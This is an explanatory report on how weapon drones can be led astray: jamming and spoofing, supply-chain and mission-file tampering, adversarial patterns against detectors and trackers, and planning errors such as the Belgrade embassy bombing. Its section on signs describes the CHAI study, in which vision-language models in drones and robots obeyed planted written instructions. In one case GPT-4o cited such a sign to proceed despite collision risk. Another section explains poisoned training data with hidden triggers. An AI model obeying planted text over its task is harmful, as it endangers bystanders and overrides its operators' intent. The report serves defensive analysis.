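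### Stray drones in the Baltic states and Finland

In March 2026, three drones came down in the Baltic states within about 48 hours while Ukraine was attacking Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea. Military Times reports that one crashed in the Varena district of south-eastern Lithuania after flying over Belarus. Another entered Latvia from Russia and exploded in the Krāslava region. The third hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 km from Ust-Luga, a port Ukraine was attacking that night. Nobody was hurt. Estonia's security service confirmed that the drone at Auvere was Ukrainian.

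In later incidents, a drone damaged an oil storage site in Latvia, and a NATO F-16 shot down another over Estonia. By August, about ten or more drones had probably strayed into Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania or Finland because of electronic warfare, according to UNIAN's summary of a report in The Times. At least four more entered Baltic airspace on the night of 10–11 November, during strikes on north-western Russia, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026).

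Russia may be redirecting some of these drones on purpose. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, sees the incidents as part of a wider Russian campaign against European countries. Mārtiņš Vargulis, a former senior official in Latvia's defence ministry, thinks Russia may have discovered that sending a few drones into NATO territory causes a lot of chaos at little cost. The incursions let Russia test air defences and create tension between Ukraine and its allies. In May, an incident in Latvia led to the defence minister losing his job and contributed to the fall of the government. These effects give Russia a motive, but they don't show that it planned any of the flights.

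Faragher told The Telegraph that Russia makes Ukrainian drones navigate as if they were much deeper inside Russia than they are, which sends them west towards NATO airspace. This fits the formula, since a false shift to the east moves a drone west. But a defender who cared only about the ports might do the same, because a shift in the opposite direction would send drones further into Russia, perhaps towards St Petersburg. The direction alone therefore cannot show that Russia wanted the drones to reach Estonia.

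The drones could also have strayed because of jamming meant to protect the ports. Military Times reported that Western officials had described the March incidents as accidents. A Latvian commander said the drone in his country had most likely veered off course or been affected by electronic warfare. According to UNIAN, Russia has for years run a powerful transmitter in Kaliningrad that blocks GPS over hundreds of kilometres.

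Some of the targets were up to 1,000 km from Ukrainian territory. A drone that lost satellite navigation at the start and drifted 2 km per 100 km would be 20 km off course by the end. If its planned route ran close to the border, it could cross into Estonia without any false signal. Drift explains the Lithuanian case much less well. Varena is about 250 km from Ukraine, where the same rate gives an error of only 5 km, and about 700 km from Primorsk, the port that Ukraine had attacked. Unless the planned route already ran beside Lithuania, something else must have gone wrong, such as spoofing or a fault in the drone. Drift also requires some loss of satellite navigation, so it usually occurs together with jamming.

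A drone that has strayed off course may still attack something. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for unmanned systems, suggested that Ukrainian drones may have hit the oil tanks in Latvia because the tanks looked like targets in Russia. A jammed drone's software cannot detect that the drone has crossed a border. If he is right, interference diverted the drones to Latvia, where their recognition software identified the tanks as targets.

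Russia could hardly have used a false signal to steer the drone into the chimney at Auvere, although the chimney also looks like a chosen target. An error of a few dozen metres would have made the drone miss, and it may have hit the chimney by accident while flying low.

On the published evidence, Russian measures to protect the ports are the most likely cause of most of the incidents, and drift probably made some of them worse. Russia may have redirected a few drones deliberately, or stopped trying to avoid a side effect it found useful. The pattern of crashes is a poor guide to the cause because drones that fly west into NATO countries get much more public attention than those that stray east and come down in Russia.

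Investigators could learn more from recovered drones if their memory survived. A sudden jump in a drone's position, or a steady disagreement between its satellite and inertial navigation, would point to spoofing. A loss of satellite signals followed by a slow divergence from the route would point to jamming and drift. Neither would show what the Russian operators intended, and their intent may affect who has to answer for the damage. Evidence of intent would more likely come from intercepted orders, or from repeated false signals that pushed drones towards NATO territory when pushing them another way would have protected the port just as well.

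## Can the software and mission data be secured before launch?

False navigation signals usually affect a drone only while it is in range of the transmitter. A change to its software or target file before launch lasts for the whole flight, even if the drone has no command link and doesn't use satellite navigation. Engineers can make such changes much harder to carry out, and for small programs they can prove that certain flaws are absent. Neither measure helps much against someone who has permission to prepare the weapon, or against malware on that person's computer.

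### From the chip factory to the launch site

The drone bound for the fuel depot is built from parts made by many suppliers. Someone at a chip factory could add a hidden circuit, or a dealer could sell counterfeit chips. A bad chip can easily make the drone crash. Sending the drone to a chosen place is much harder, because the saboteur would have to know in advance which program will run on the chip and where it will store the target. Tampering with parts that come with their own software, such as satellite receivers, is more practical because that software already handles the drone's position.

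Developers also build on code that other people wrote. Many American weapons use commercial and open-source software and inherit its flaws, according to *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Some of these flaws are deliberate. In 2024 the software engineer Andres Freund noticed that logging in to a computer took half a second too long, and he traced the delay to a back door in xz Utils, a free compression library. A volunteer had hidden it there after spending about two years earning the maintainer's trust.

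An intruder can also alter the program while the developer's computers are assembling it, without changing the source code. Russian intelligence did this to the American software company SolarWinds in 2020. The company signed and distributed the altered update itself, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Attackers can also tamper with an update after its release. Shrestha and colleagues describe how an attacker can modify and repackage a drone maker's official update, then gain complete control of the drone if someone installs it.

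The file that holds the target is the easiest thing to alter. One degree of latitude is about 111 km, so changing the second decimal digit by one moves the target about 1.1 km. An insider can do this without knowing anything about chips or code, and the drone will fly normally.

The computers that prepare missions therefore need as much protection as the weapon. In 2011 malware infected computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews flew Predator and Reaper drones. According to Shrestha and colleagues, it recorded pilots' keystrokes, spread through removable drives and survived repeated attempts to remove it. Crews used such drives to carry map updates and video between computers that had no network connection.

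The US Air Force gave a milder account, in which the malware stole login details from a separate support network and never affected flying. Shrestha and colleagues write that the virus infiltrated the drones, but the public evidence points only to computers on the ground. Even on the Air Force's account, malware crossed a gap meant to keep it out. A weapon with no radio has a similar gap, which malware could cross when someone loads the target by cable or from a drive.

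### What a signature can check

Digital signatures can authenticate software and mission files as well as radio commands. A shared secret key like MAVLink's is a weakness if an enemy captures a drone, so developers normally sign files with a private key that stays with the developer or the commander. The drone holds only the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them.

RSA is one common method. The signer uses a function such as SHA-256 to turn the file into a number *h*, then computes the signature

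*s* = *h*^*d* mod *N*

where *d* is the private key and "mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by *N*. The drone computes *h* from its own copy of the file and checks that

*s*^*e* mod *N* = *h*

where *e* and *N* are public. With the toy values *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a file with *h* = 2 gets the signature 2⁷ mod 33 = 29, and 29³ mod 33 is 2 again. Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out *d* and forge signatures. In real use *N* has more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to find its factors with today's computers.

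Secure boot checks the software's signatures every time someone switches on the drone. The chip contains a small start-up program and a fingerprint of the developer's public key, both in memory that nobody can rewrite. The start-up program checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the operating system, which checks the flight software. If any check fails, the drone does not start, so a repackaged update would not run.

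The SolarWinds update would have passed secure boot because the company had signed it. Secure boot establishes who approved a program, but a careless developer can approve one full of flaws. The check also happens only at start-up, so an intruder who exploits a flaw later can alter the copy running in memory. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the drone also needs a version counter that can only go up, which lets it reject old versions.

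The start-up program can also have flaws. In 2019 a researcher published one that affected several generations of iPhones. Apple could not fix the flaw in phones it had already sold, because the program was in memory that nobody could rewrite.

A signature can also protect the target data. The commander's staff sign a file containing the coordinates, the route, the drone's serial number and the hours during which the order is valid. If someone changes even one digit, the signature no longer matches. The file also will not work after it expires or in a different drone.

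But a signature cannot show that the coordinates were right when the officer signed them. Malware on the planning computer could show the fuel depot on the screen while passing a file with different coordinates to the signing program. One defence is to open the finished file on a separate computer with different software and check the target on that computer's map before signing.

Commanders can also require two people to approve each target, and the drone can enforce this by accepting only mission files signed with two different keys. How much this helps depends on how independently the second person checks. Suppose 1 file in 100 has the wrong target. If the second officer works from the original order and catches nine errors out of ten, 1 file in 1,000 gets through with the wrong target. If she only looks at her colleague's screen and catches one error in ten, 9 in 1,000 get through. She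 would catch almost nothing if malware controlled that screen. Two officers can also conspire, and a unit that launches a hundred drones a night will be tempted to approve files without reading them.

Tamper-resistant chips protect secret keys by doing the calculations internally and never releasing the key. Some designs also erase the key if someone opens the case. Storing the key this way would fix the weakness in PX4 drones, which keep their link key on a removable memory card. A public key isn't secret, but it needs protection too, because an insider who replaced it with their own could sign new targets for that drone.

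A drone can also encrypt its mission data so that an enemy can't read routes and targets from the wreckage, though investigators in Zaporizhzhia recovered a computer that wasn't encrypted. Encryption and tamper-resistant chips protect a drone better when it is switched off than when it is running, because an intruder who controls the main processor can usually get the chip to decrypt files.

### What testers found in real weapons

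These protections work only if people set them up properly and keep them up to date. Pentagon testers found flaws that put the mission at risk in nearly all the major weapons under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. GAO reported in 2018 that one team of two got into a system in an hour and took full control in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, though one test official said such times mean little because a determined enemy can spend months on a password. Several weapons used software with its default password unchanged, and the testers looked up the password online.

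One weapon was well protected against remote users but not against insiders or "near-siders", people who can physically reach a system but do not have permission to use it. A drone with a closed command chain could easily have the same strengths and weaknesses, since its designers have removed remote access but left the ports that technicians use.

Developers did not always fix the flaws that testers found. In one case, they had corrected only 1 of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the others to take control again. Operators also missed attacks in progress. One test team worked unnoticed for several weeks. When another team rebooted a system, its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal.

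GAO's findings seem more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it. The testers usually had only days or weeks, and in one case 41 hours. The tests GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts, and one team could not attack the contractor's network even though the weapon depended on it. Some programme officials objected, however, that the testers received more information than an enemy would have. GAO did not name the weapons, and their makers may have fixed the flaws before the weapons entered service.

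More recent results, in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, look somewhat better. The office judged 6 of 12 systems survivable in the year to September 2025, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. It judged four not survivable and two only partly so, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Survivability also covers physical attack and electronic warfare, and with only 12 systems, the improvement could be due to chance. If each system still had a 30% chance of passing, six or more would pass in about one year in eight.

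DOT&E also reports that its attack teams are finding it harder to get into military networks and stay there. Better defences could explain this, but the office also says the teams need more resources. In nine missions, teams tested the physical security of military buildings, and at several sites they found gaps that let them reach computer systems.

The software that plans attacks has had less scrutiny. American commanders plan and direct air campaigns from air operations centres, where the Air Force is installing new software, called Block 20, in stages. The Air Force did not test the Block 20 supply chain in the 2025 fiscal year, although DOT&E had recommended a cyber assessment of it in each of its three previous annual reports. Block 20 was present during a February 2025 test at one centre, but the testers could not collect usable data on it, partly because the programme office gave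 them too little support. An intruder in such software might change a target long before anyone signs a mission file.

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the Pentagon cut the test office's civilian posts from 126, of which 20 were vacant, to 30. The reorganisation also shortened the list of programmes the office oversees. The Office of Senator Warren (2026), citing GAO, says the list fell from 265 to 173, whereas Breaking Defense says it stood at 173 before 90 programmes were removed. Most likely 173 is the number that remained, since 265 minus 173 is 92, close to the 90 reported removed. If so, the office went from 2.5 programmes per civilian employee to nearly 6 per post.

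Some of the remaining staff told GAO's auditors that they now had to cover fields outside their expertise. They also worried that the armed services could use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some tests (GAO, 2026). With fewer people looking, a drop in reported flaws would be weak evidence that weapons had become safer.

AI is making software flaws quicker to find. Vignard recounts a 2016 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which programs had to find and patch flaws within seconds instead of the usual months. In the final of a later DARPA contest, in August 2025, systems using language models found most of the flaws the organisers had planted in open-source software, and some real ones. DOT&E's 2026 report describes a newly completed military project, CADAVER, meant to use AI to find weaknesses in complex software automatically. Attackers can run similar tools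 on software from a captured drone, and they need only one usable flaw. Defenders have the source code, which usually makes the search easier, but they have to correct each flaw, test the fix and install it on drones that may already be in crates near the front. If they correct only 1 flaw in 20, a faster search helps them little and may help their enemy a lot. Corrections are easier to deliver with single-use drones in one respect, because the next batch can leave the factory with the corrected software.

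### Proving that code is correct

Testing shows what a program does in the cases that someone tries. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program follows a written specification in every case. For example, suppose the specification allows a drone's warhead to explode only within 50 metres of the stored target. The program works out how many whole metres the drone is east or west of the target (*x*) and north or south of it (*y*), then checks that

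*x*² + *y*² < 2,500

Even with the right formula, the program can get the distance wrong. If it stores the sum as a 32-bit number, the largest value it can hold is 4,294,967,295, after which it starts again from zero. When the drone is 65,536 metres from the target, the sum is one more than that limit, so the program calculates a distance of zero and sets off the warhead.

The error affects only a ring about 2 cm wide. If a drone starts 80 km away and checks its position once per metre, rounding to whole metres, it will trigger the error on about 1 flight in 50. Twenty test flights would have about a two-in-three chance of missing it.

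To verify the program, engineers try to prove that, for every possible *x* and *y*, it allows an explosion only if the distance is less than 50 metres. The proof starts from the code and the rules of 32-bit arithmetic. It fails because the claim is false on the ring, and the failed step shows where the flaw is. After they switch to larger numbers, the proof succeeds for every pair of 32-bit values. There are 2⁶⁴ such pairs, and testing them one by one at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

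A whole drone may run millions of lines of code, which is too many to prove this way. seL4 makes the task smaller. It is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009 a team at the Australian research institute NICTA finished proving that seL4's roughly 9,000 lines of code match their specification. In symbols,

behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows

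so anything true of every behaviour in the specification is also true of the code. A separate program checked each step of the proof. The team later proved that the specification prevents one program from altering another's data without permission. Further work extended the result from the source code to the machine instructions that some processors actually run.

The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, roughly half of them spent on methods and tools that other projects could reuse. Without reusing that work, proving a million lines at the same rate would take more than 2,000 person-years. Developers can instead divide a drone's software into compartments and rely on seL4 to keep them apart. The camera software, for example, can then remain unproved, because an intruder who takes it over cannot rewrite the target file.

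### The attack on Little Bird

DARPA tried this approach in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which began in 2012. It hired a team of hackers to attack drones before and after researchers improved them. The first drone was a commercial quadcopter, which the hackers took over without much trouble. The researchers then rewrote its flight software in a programming language that rules out common memory errors, and added authentication to the radio link. The hackers were given the new source code but could not take control.

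The second aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. In 2015 the hackers had six weeks to attack it. The engineers gave them administrator access to the compartment that ran the camera software, which a real intruder would first have to gain. The hackers could crash that compartment, but they could not break out of it or disturb the flight controls. In 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot while malicious software attacked it from inside, and it stayed under control.

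These trials are better evidence than a test in which the hackers start from outside, because they show what happens after part of the defence has failed. But they show only that a few skilled people failed in a limited time. The proof also covers methods the hackers did not think of, but only for the verified parts, and much of the helicopter's software was unverified. In 2021 DARPA took a quadcopter with HACMS software to DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, and nobody broke into it there either.

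Proofs are also difficult to maintain because each applies to only one version of the code, so even a small change can mean redoing part of the work. That is a serious drawback for drones whose makers keep adapting them to new jamming. DARPA's next programme, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, built tools for planning compartments and security checks at the design stage, and Collins Aerospace tried them on mission software for the Chinook helicopter. Another programme, PROVERS, started work in 2024 and was planned to last several years. It aims to let engineers without special training write proofs and repair them when the code changes. If it succeeds, verification could become practical for cheaper weapons.

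### Where the proof stops

seL4's proofs hold only if the processor works correctly. In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in many common processors that let one program read another's data. The proofs did not rule out such leaks, because the cause was in the hardware.

A faulty chip can also change a target by accident. Drones commonly store latitude as a binary number, in ten-millionths of a degree. An error in the last digit moves the target about 1 cm, while an error in the 21st digit from the end moves it nearly 12 km. The drone could detect the change by checking the mission file's signature again shortly before it attacks, unless the same fault affects the check.

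A proof about software also assumes that sensor readings are correct. In the 50-metre example, the engineers proved that the warhead explodes only when the drone's *calculated* position is close to the stored target. False satellite signals can still make the warhead explode somewhere else without invalidating the proof. Compartments do not solve this either. If the camera guides the final approach, its software has to send the target's position to the flight software. seL4 would deliver a false position from an intruder, or from a recognition program trained on corrupted images, as reliably as a true one.

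A proof also does not prevent an authorised officer from choosing the wrong target. If the officer signs a file with a hospital's coordinates and a colleague adds the second signature, the drone will fly to the hospital even though secure boot, the signature checks and the verified code all work as designed. Engineers could program the drone to refuse any target within 500 metres of a place on a stored list of protected sites, and could prove that the code follows this rule. The rule would stop the two officers only if the hospital was on the list and they could not sign a new list themselves, so only someone who does not choose targets should be able to change the list.

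## Can the weapon's camera and target recognition be deceived?

A drone with signed software, verified code and the right mission file can still be deceived if it steers by its camera. The scene in front of the camera can't be authenticated, so an enemy can mislead the drone by placing something in its view, without any access to the drone itself. How well this works depends on how the software identifies targets in an image.

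### From an image to a box

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. A detector turns these numbers into a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a label such as "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Most modern detectors are neural networks, long chains of calculations with millions of adjustable weights. Developers train the network on thousands of images in which people have drawn the boxes. After each batch of images, a training program adjusts the weights slightly so that the network's boxes come closer to those people drew.

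The software then discards every box whose score is below a threshold. If several boxes overlap on the same object, it keeps the one with the highest score. With a threshold of 0.5, it keeps a truck that scores 0.9 as a possible target and discards one that scores 0.4. Nobody can assume that nine out of ten objects that score 0.9 are trucks unless the developers have checked this on images like those the drone will capture.

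A detector treats each frame separately, so it can't by itself stay on one truck among several. A tracker does that, and last-mile software includes one. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a study of drones that follow a person by camera, describes trackers that propose several boxes in each frame, score each for its resemblance to a stored picture of the object, and keep the best match. A consumer drone turns to follow the box and moves forwards or backwards to keep it the same size, whereas an attack drone keeps going until it hits the target.

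### Decoys and camouflage

A defender can set out decoys for the detector to find, or camouflage the real targets. An inflatable tank has the outline and colours of a real one, so a detector that relies on those features may well give it a high score. Camouflage can be simple too. In 2023 Russia began laying car tyres over the wings of parked bombers, and an American military technology official later said that this makes it hard for computer vision to recognise an aircraft.

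Suppose a drone searches an area with 5 real tanks and 15 decoys, and its detector accepts all the tanks and two-thirds of the decoys as targets. If the drone attacks one of the 15 accepted objects at random, it hits a real tank only a third of the time. The enemy doesn't need to know anything about the drone's software. A decoy also gives the enemy good control over where the weapon lands, because the drone steers towards it regardless of its navigation data. If an operator marks the target before the software takes over, the decoy has to fool the operator first.

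### Patterns designed against the detector

Ordinary camouflage imitates the background. An adversarial pattern instead exploits the detector's arithmetic, and to a person it may look like a colourful poster. Suppose, as a simplification, that the score depends on a single sum *z* over all the pixels:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

A truck with a score of 0.9 has *z* ≈ 2.2. Someone covers part of it with a sheet that fills 10,000 pixels, and changing the shade of any one pixel moves *z* up or down by 0.0003. Random changes mostly cancel, so *z* typically moves by about 0.03. But if a designer with a copy of the detector chooses each shade to lower *z*, the changes together lower it by 3, to −0.8, and the score falls to 0.31, below the threshold.

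A real pattern has to work when printed, in sunlight and from a distance. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested this on three cars, with a printed sheet about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof. They knew every detail of the detector, an older model called YOLOv3. When the cars were filmed from a building about 40 metres up, their average scores fell to between 20% and 34% of normal. Results from a drone at about 60 metres varied more. The score fell to 21% of normal in a recording made in shade, but only to 51% and 75% in two made in sunlight. A car that normally scores 0.9 would score 0.19 with the drop to 21%, but 0.67 with the drop to 75%, which is still enough for the weapon to attack it.

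Patterns laid around the car worked best when Woo and Lee pasted them into images digitally, but outdoors they worked less well than the roof sheet. Part of the effect comes from covering the roof with anything. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered the score by 29%, compared with 73% for the designed one.

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured which colours their printer could produce and designed two-metre roof decals within those limits. In simulation, the decals hardly affected four detectors, which lost the vehicle at most 2.6 percentage points more often than with an ordinary decal of the same size.

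The decals worked better against some programs that label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, but only when the camera was low and almost directly overhead. Against one such program, the simulated success rate was 69% at 19 to 30 metres but under 4% at 50 to 63 metres. It was zero when the camera was more than 60 degrees off the vertical. An attack drone diving at a shallow angle would see little of a roof decal until very late.

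Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect in a physical test with printed decals. However, the test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate that the simulation had predicted, because it could exclude only rates above 13.3%.

They also compared two kinds of decal on 24 simulated images. A decal designed separately for each image succeeded every time, while a universal one that had to work on every vehicle succeeded 42% of the time and mostly just hid what it covered. An enemy can't know in advance exactly what picture the drone will take, so the universal result is the better guide to how decals would perform in war. Digital demonstrations on a single image therefore make these attacks look much more reliable than they are.

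### Pulling a tracker off its target

*FlyTrap* attacks the tracker with a printed umbrella. The person the drone is following opens the umbrella and points it at the camera, and the tracker locks on to a small part of the pattern. The box that marks the target in the camera image then shrinks. The drone's software treats this as a sign that the person is moving away, so the drone moves closer.

An object's width in the image is proportional to its real width divided by its distance. If the tracker's box shrinks to a fraction *s* of its proper width, a drone that started at distance *d* has to close to

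*s* × *d*

before the box regains its original size. At *s* = 0.5, a drone 12 metres away closes to 6 metres. Some of the patterns have smaller shapes nested inside larger ones, so that the box keeps shrinking as the drone approaches.

Xie and colleagues tested the umbrellas on three consumer drones in real flight, ten times each, without access to the drones' software.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m (net-gun range) | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m (crash) |
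|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 8 of 10 |

With only six successes in ten flights, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Only one of the umbrella designs worked on these drones, and its pattern happened to resemble a standing person.

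The study also reports success rates of 100% against trackers whose workings the researchers knew, but in those tests an experimenter carried the drone forward as the tracker's box shrank. Starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres, so some runs began within the 9 metres that counted as success. On a stricter test, the drone came within half a metre in every run with the nested patterns and in none with the others.

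*FlyTrap* is relevant to weapons because the tracker stopped following a person and followed a piece of printed cloth instead. Drawing an attack drone closer is no defence, since it is already approaching its target. A pattern placed beside a truck, or carried away from it, might in principle draw the drone off the truck, but *FlyTrap* did not test this.

The attack is also limited by its short range. The umbrella worked well up to about 20 metres and might work at 30 or 40. A drone diving at 90 km/h covers the last 20 metres in 0.8 seconds. If it can accelerate sideways at 10 m/s², a false box could shift it by about 3 metres in that time, enough to make it miss a motorcycle but not to send it to another street. A larger pattern would work from farther away, because a sheet ten times as wide looks the same size at ten times the distance, but it would be much harder to carry and hide.

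### Signs that a drone can read

Some experimental drones use a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and outputs text. The model can read text in the camera's view, so an enemy can place written instructions there. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for wording and colours that would make a model follow a sign instead of its task. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) calls the work the first academic study of such attacks on machines that act in the physical world.

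All the drone results in *CHAI* come from simulation. In one test, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, one clear and the other covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but when the other roof had a sign reading "Safe to land", it landed there in 92% of runs. In a test closer to targeting, a search program had to find a police car from Santa Cruz, and the researchers put the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, attacks of this kind made the program pick the wrong car in 92% of images.

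In the one physical test, a small robot on wheels faced a vehicle blocking its way and a printed sign instructing it to proceed. GPT-4o ordered the robot forward in 88% of cases with the sign on the other vehicle and 93% with the sign to one side, compared with 4% without a sign. In one case its written explanation mentioned the risk of a collision and then cited the sign as a reason to go ahead. InternVL, a smaller open model, followed the sign in 54% of cases when it was on the vehicle and 42% when it was to one side. Burbano and colleagues attribute a similar gap in the simulated tests to GPT-4o's better reading. More capable models are therefore not necessarily safer, though newer ones than these may have learned to disregard such signs.

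The attack in *CHAI* assumes that the enemy knows roughly what instructions the model has received, and it works only on systems that can read text. A cheap last-mile module is unlikely to run a vision-language model. Neither *CHAI* nor *FlyTrap* involved a fielded weapon. They show weaknesses in two kinds of software, but they don't show that an enemy has diverted a weapon or could do so reliably.

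### Poisoned training data

An enemy can also corrupt the examples a detector learns from. Suppose a developer trains a detector on 100,000 images, and someone has altered 500 of them so that every tank with a yellow square on its turret is labeled "tractor". The detector learns this false rule but performs normally in tests, because the test images contain no yellow squares. In 2017 researchers at New York University used this method to build a traffic-sign detector that mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed-limit sign.

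Data poisoning is a form of hacking because it changes the program, but the change has no effect until the trigger appears in the camera's view. The developer's signature would still be valid, as it was on the SolarWinds update. Wilson and Donnelly list data poisoning as a vulnerability of autonomous drones in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*. No confirmed case involving a weapon seems to be public, though a careful attacker would leave little evidence.

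An enemy would normally need access to the images before training, but not if the weapon keeps learning in the field. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that camouflage and deception could then create weaknesses in how the weapon adapts. For example, an enemy could repeatedly park decoys under one kind of netting. If the weapon learned to treat anything under such netting as fake, it would ignore real tanks put there later.

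### Defences

Combining several types of sensor can make a drone harder to deceive. A printed sheet may confuse a camera, but it doesn't give off the heat of an engine, which an infrared sensor could detect. Wilson and Donnelly describe drones that combine visible and infrared images with radar and sound. If a decoy fools the camera 10% of the time and the heat sensor 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, it fools both only 1% of the time. A drone that attacks only when both sensors agree also misses more real targets. If each sensor recognises 90% of them, both together recognise only 81%. A decoy with a heater inside can fool both sensors at once, so their errors are no longer independent. Extra sensors also add weight and cost, which are hard to accommodate in a cheap drone.

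Consistency checks test whether the tracker's box fits other evidence, such as how a pedestrian moves. Xie and colleagues tried three published checks on recorded or simulated flights. The first raised the alarm for 61% of the umbrella attacks, but only 3% once the researchers had redesigned the pattern to evade it. The second, stricter check also looked for a human body in the right pose. It caught 52% of the redesigned attacks but also raised the alarm 66% of the time for an ordinary umbrella. The third missed the attack at every setting.

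**Training on attacks.** Developers can add adversarial patterns to training images and keep the correct labels, so that the detector learns to ignore the patterns. This helps mainly against similar patterns, and an enemy who captures a drone can copy the retrained detector and design a new pattern against it. Xie and colleagues knew of no such training for trackers that follow a single object. For vision-language models, Burbano and colleagues propose filters that recognise written commands in an image and training that teaches the models to disregard them, but they tested neither.

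The drone can abandon the attack if its confidence score falls below a threshold or a check detects a problem. This protects bystanders from some mistakes, but not from deception that produces a wrong answer with high confidence. The *FlyTrap* patterns are designed to produce such answers, because a tracking drone reacts only to boxes with high scores.

If a drone abandons attacks when its target recognition is too uncertain, the enemy can also stop it by creating uncertainty, without having to deceive it. Suppose drones hit 75% of the time, and a check like the strict one in *FlyTrap* makes them abandon 66% of attacks on anything under an ordinary umbrella. Their hit rate falls to about 26%, so a unit needs almost four drones per hit instead of 1.3. Umbrellas cost a few dollars each. For a civilian nearby, an abandoned attack is still much better than a misdirected one. But a unit that loses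 two-thirds of its attacks will be tempted to lower the threshold or switch the check off, which leaves the drone open to deception again.

### Coordinates, cameras and the last few seconds

These attacks don't work on a weapon that flies to fixed coordinates without using a camera. If the drone bound for the fuel depot steers only by satellite and inertial navigation, it will fly to the same point even if the enemy paints the tanks, covers them with patterns or builds dummies beside them. The enemy can still falsify the drone's navigation signals or move the fuel.

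The same drone becomes vulnerable if it uses its camera to choose the exact point of impact, even for a few seconds. Suppose it follows its coordinates until it is 500 metres from the depot, then steers towards whatever looks most like the stored picture of the tank. At 180 km/h it has ten seconds left, and a convincing dummy 100 metres to one side could be well within its reach. The enemy only needs to know which objects such drones usually attack, not the coordinates.

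Designers often add a camera because satellite navigation is easy to jam. The Russian KUB loitering munition carries its warhead to specified coordinates. According to Wilson and Donnelly, a newer version, the KUB-10M, relies entirely on optical guidance instead of GPS, which makes it less vulnerable to jamming. This reliance also makes decoys and camouflage matter more.

A designer can limit the damage by having the software accept a target from the camera only if it lies within, say, 50 metres of the stored coordinates. This would keep the drone from attacking a dummy or a hospital outside that circle, though a dummy inside it could still attract the drone. False satellite signals that gave the drone a wrong position would also shift the circle.

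## How does an untampered weapon hit the wrong target?

A strike can go wrong without hacking or deception, because people choose targets badly and weapons sometimes miss or misidentify them. For example, a rule that keeps a drone within 50 metres of its stored coordinates protects a nearby hospital only if the coordinates are right.

The drone bound for the fuel depot could hit the wrong thing in four ways. Its planners may have stored the coordinates of a bakery two streets away. The coordinates may be right, but the depot may have closed three years ago and become a clinic. The drone may aim at the right tank but land 40 metres short because a control surface stuck. If it uses its camera to choose the point of impact, its software may mistake a milk tanker for a fuel tank.

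Even perfect security would not prevent these errors. A signature only shows who approved the bakery's coordinates, and a receiver that rejects false satellite signals makes the drone more likely to hit the bakery. If the planners chose the wrong place, or the place has changed use, the drone is working properly, so its own checks won't detect the mistake. Someone else has to discover it, and if they do so after launch, a drone that accepts no orders will still attack.

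### The wrong building in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, according to a news agency report archived by the Federation of American Scientists (2000). The bombs hit the building they were aimed at, but the planners had meant to destroy the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency about 300 metres away.

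The CIA had proposed the target, and its director explained the error to Congress that July in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999). His staff had the target's street address but needed coordinates. They consulted three maps, none of which showed the target building or the embassy's current location. An intelligence officer then estimated the position with methods that soldiers use to locate distant objects. In one, a soldier takes compass bearings to an object from two known points and draws them as lines on a map. The object should be where the lines cross. A one-degree error shifts a line by about 87 metres at 5 km. That is accurate enough to find a hill, but Tenet said nobody should use such methods to aim bombs.

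The CIA reviewed the target in three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The file contained no warning that the location was approximate, so the military reviewers assumed it was exact. They compared the coordinates on the target's data sheet with those an analyst had entered in a database, a check that Tenet called circular. Because one set was a copy of the other, the check could catch a typing error but couldn't show that the coordinates belonged to the wrong building.

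The reviewers also looked for embassies, hospitals and schools nearby. Their databases still had the Chinese embassy at its old address, about four miles away, although it had moved in 1996 and American officials had visited the new building. A 1997 intelligence report gave the right address, but nobody had entered it in the databases. Tenet explained that analysts built these databases to catalogue targets rather than places to avoid.

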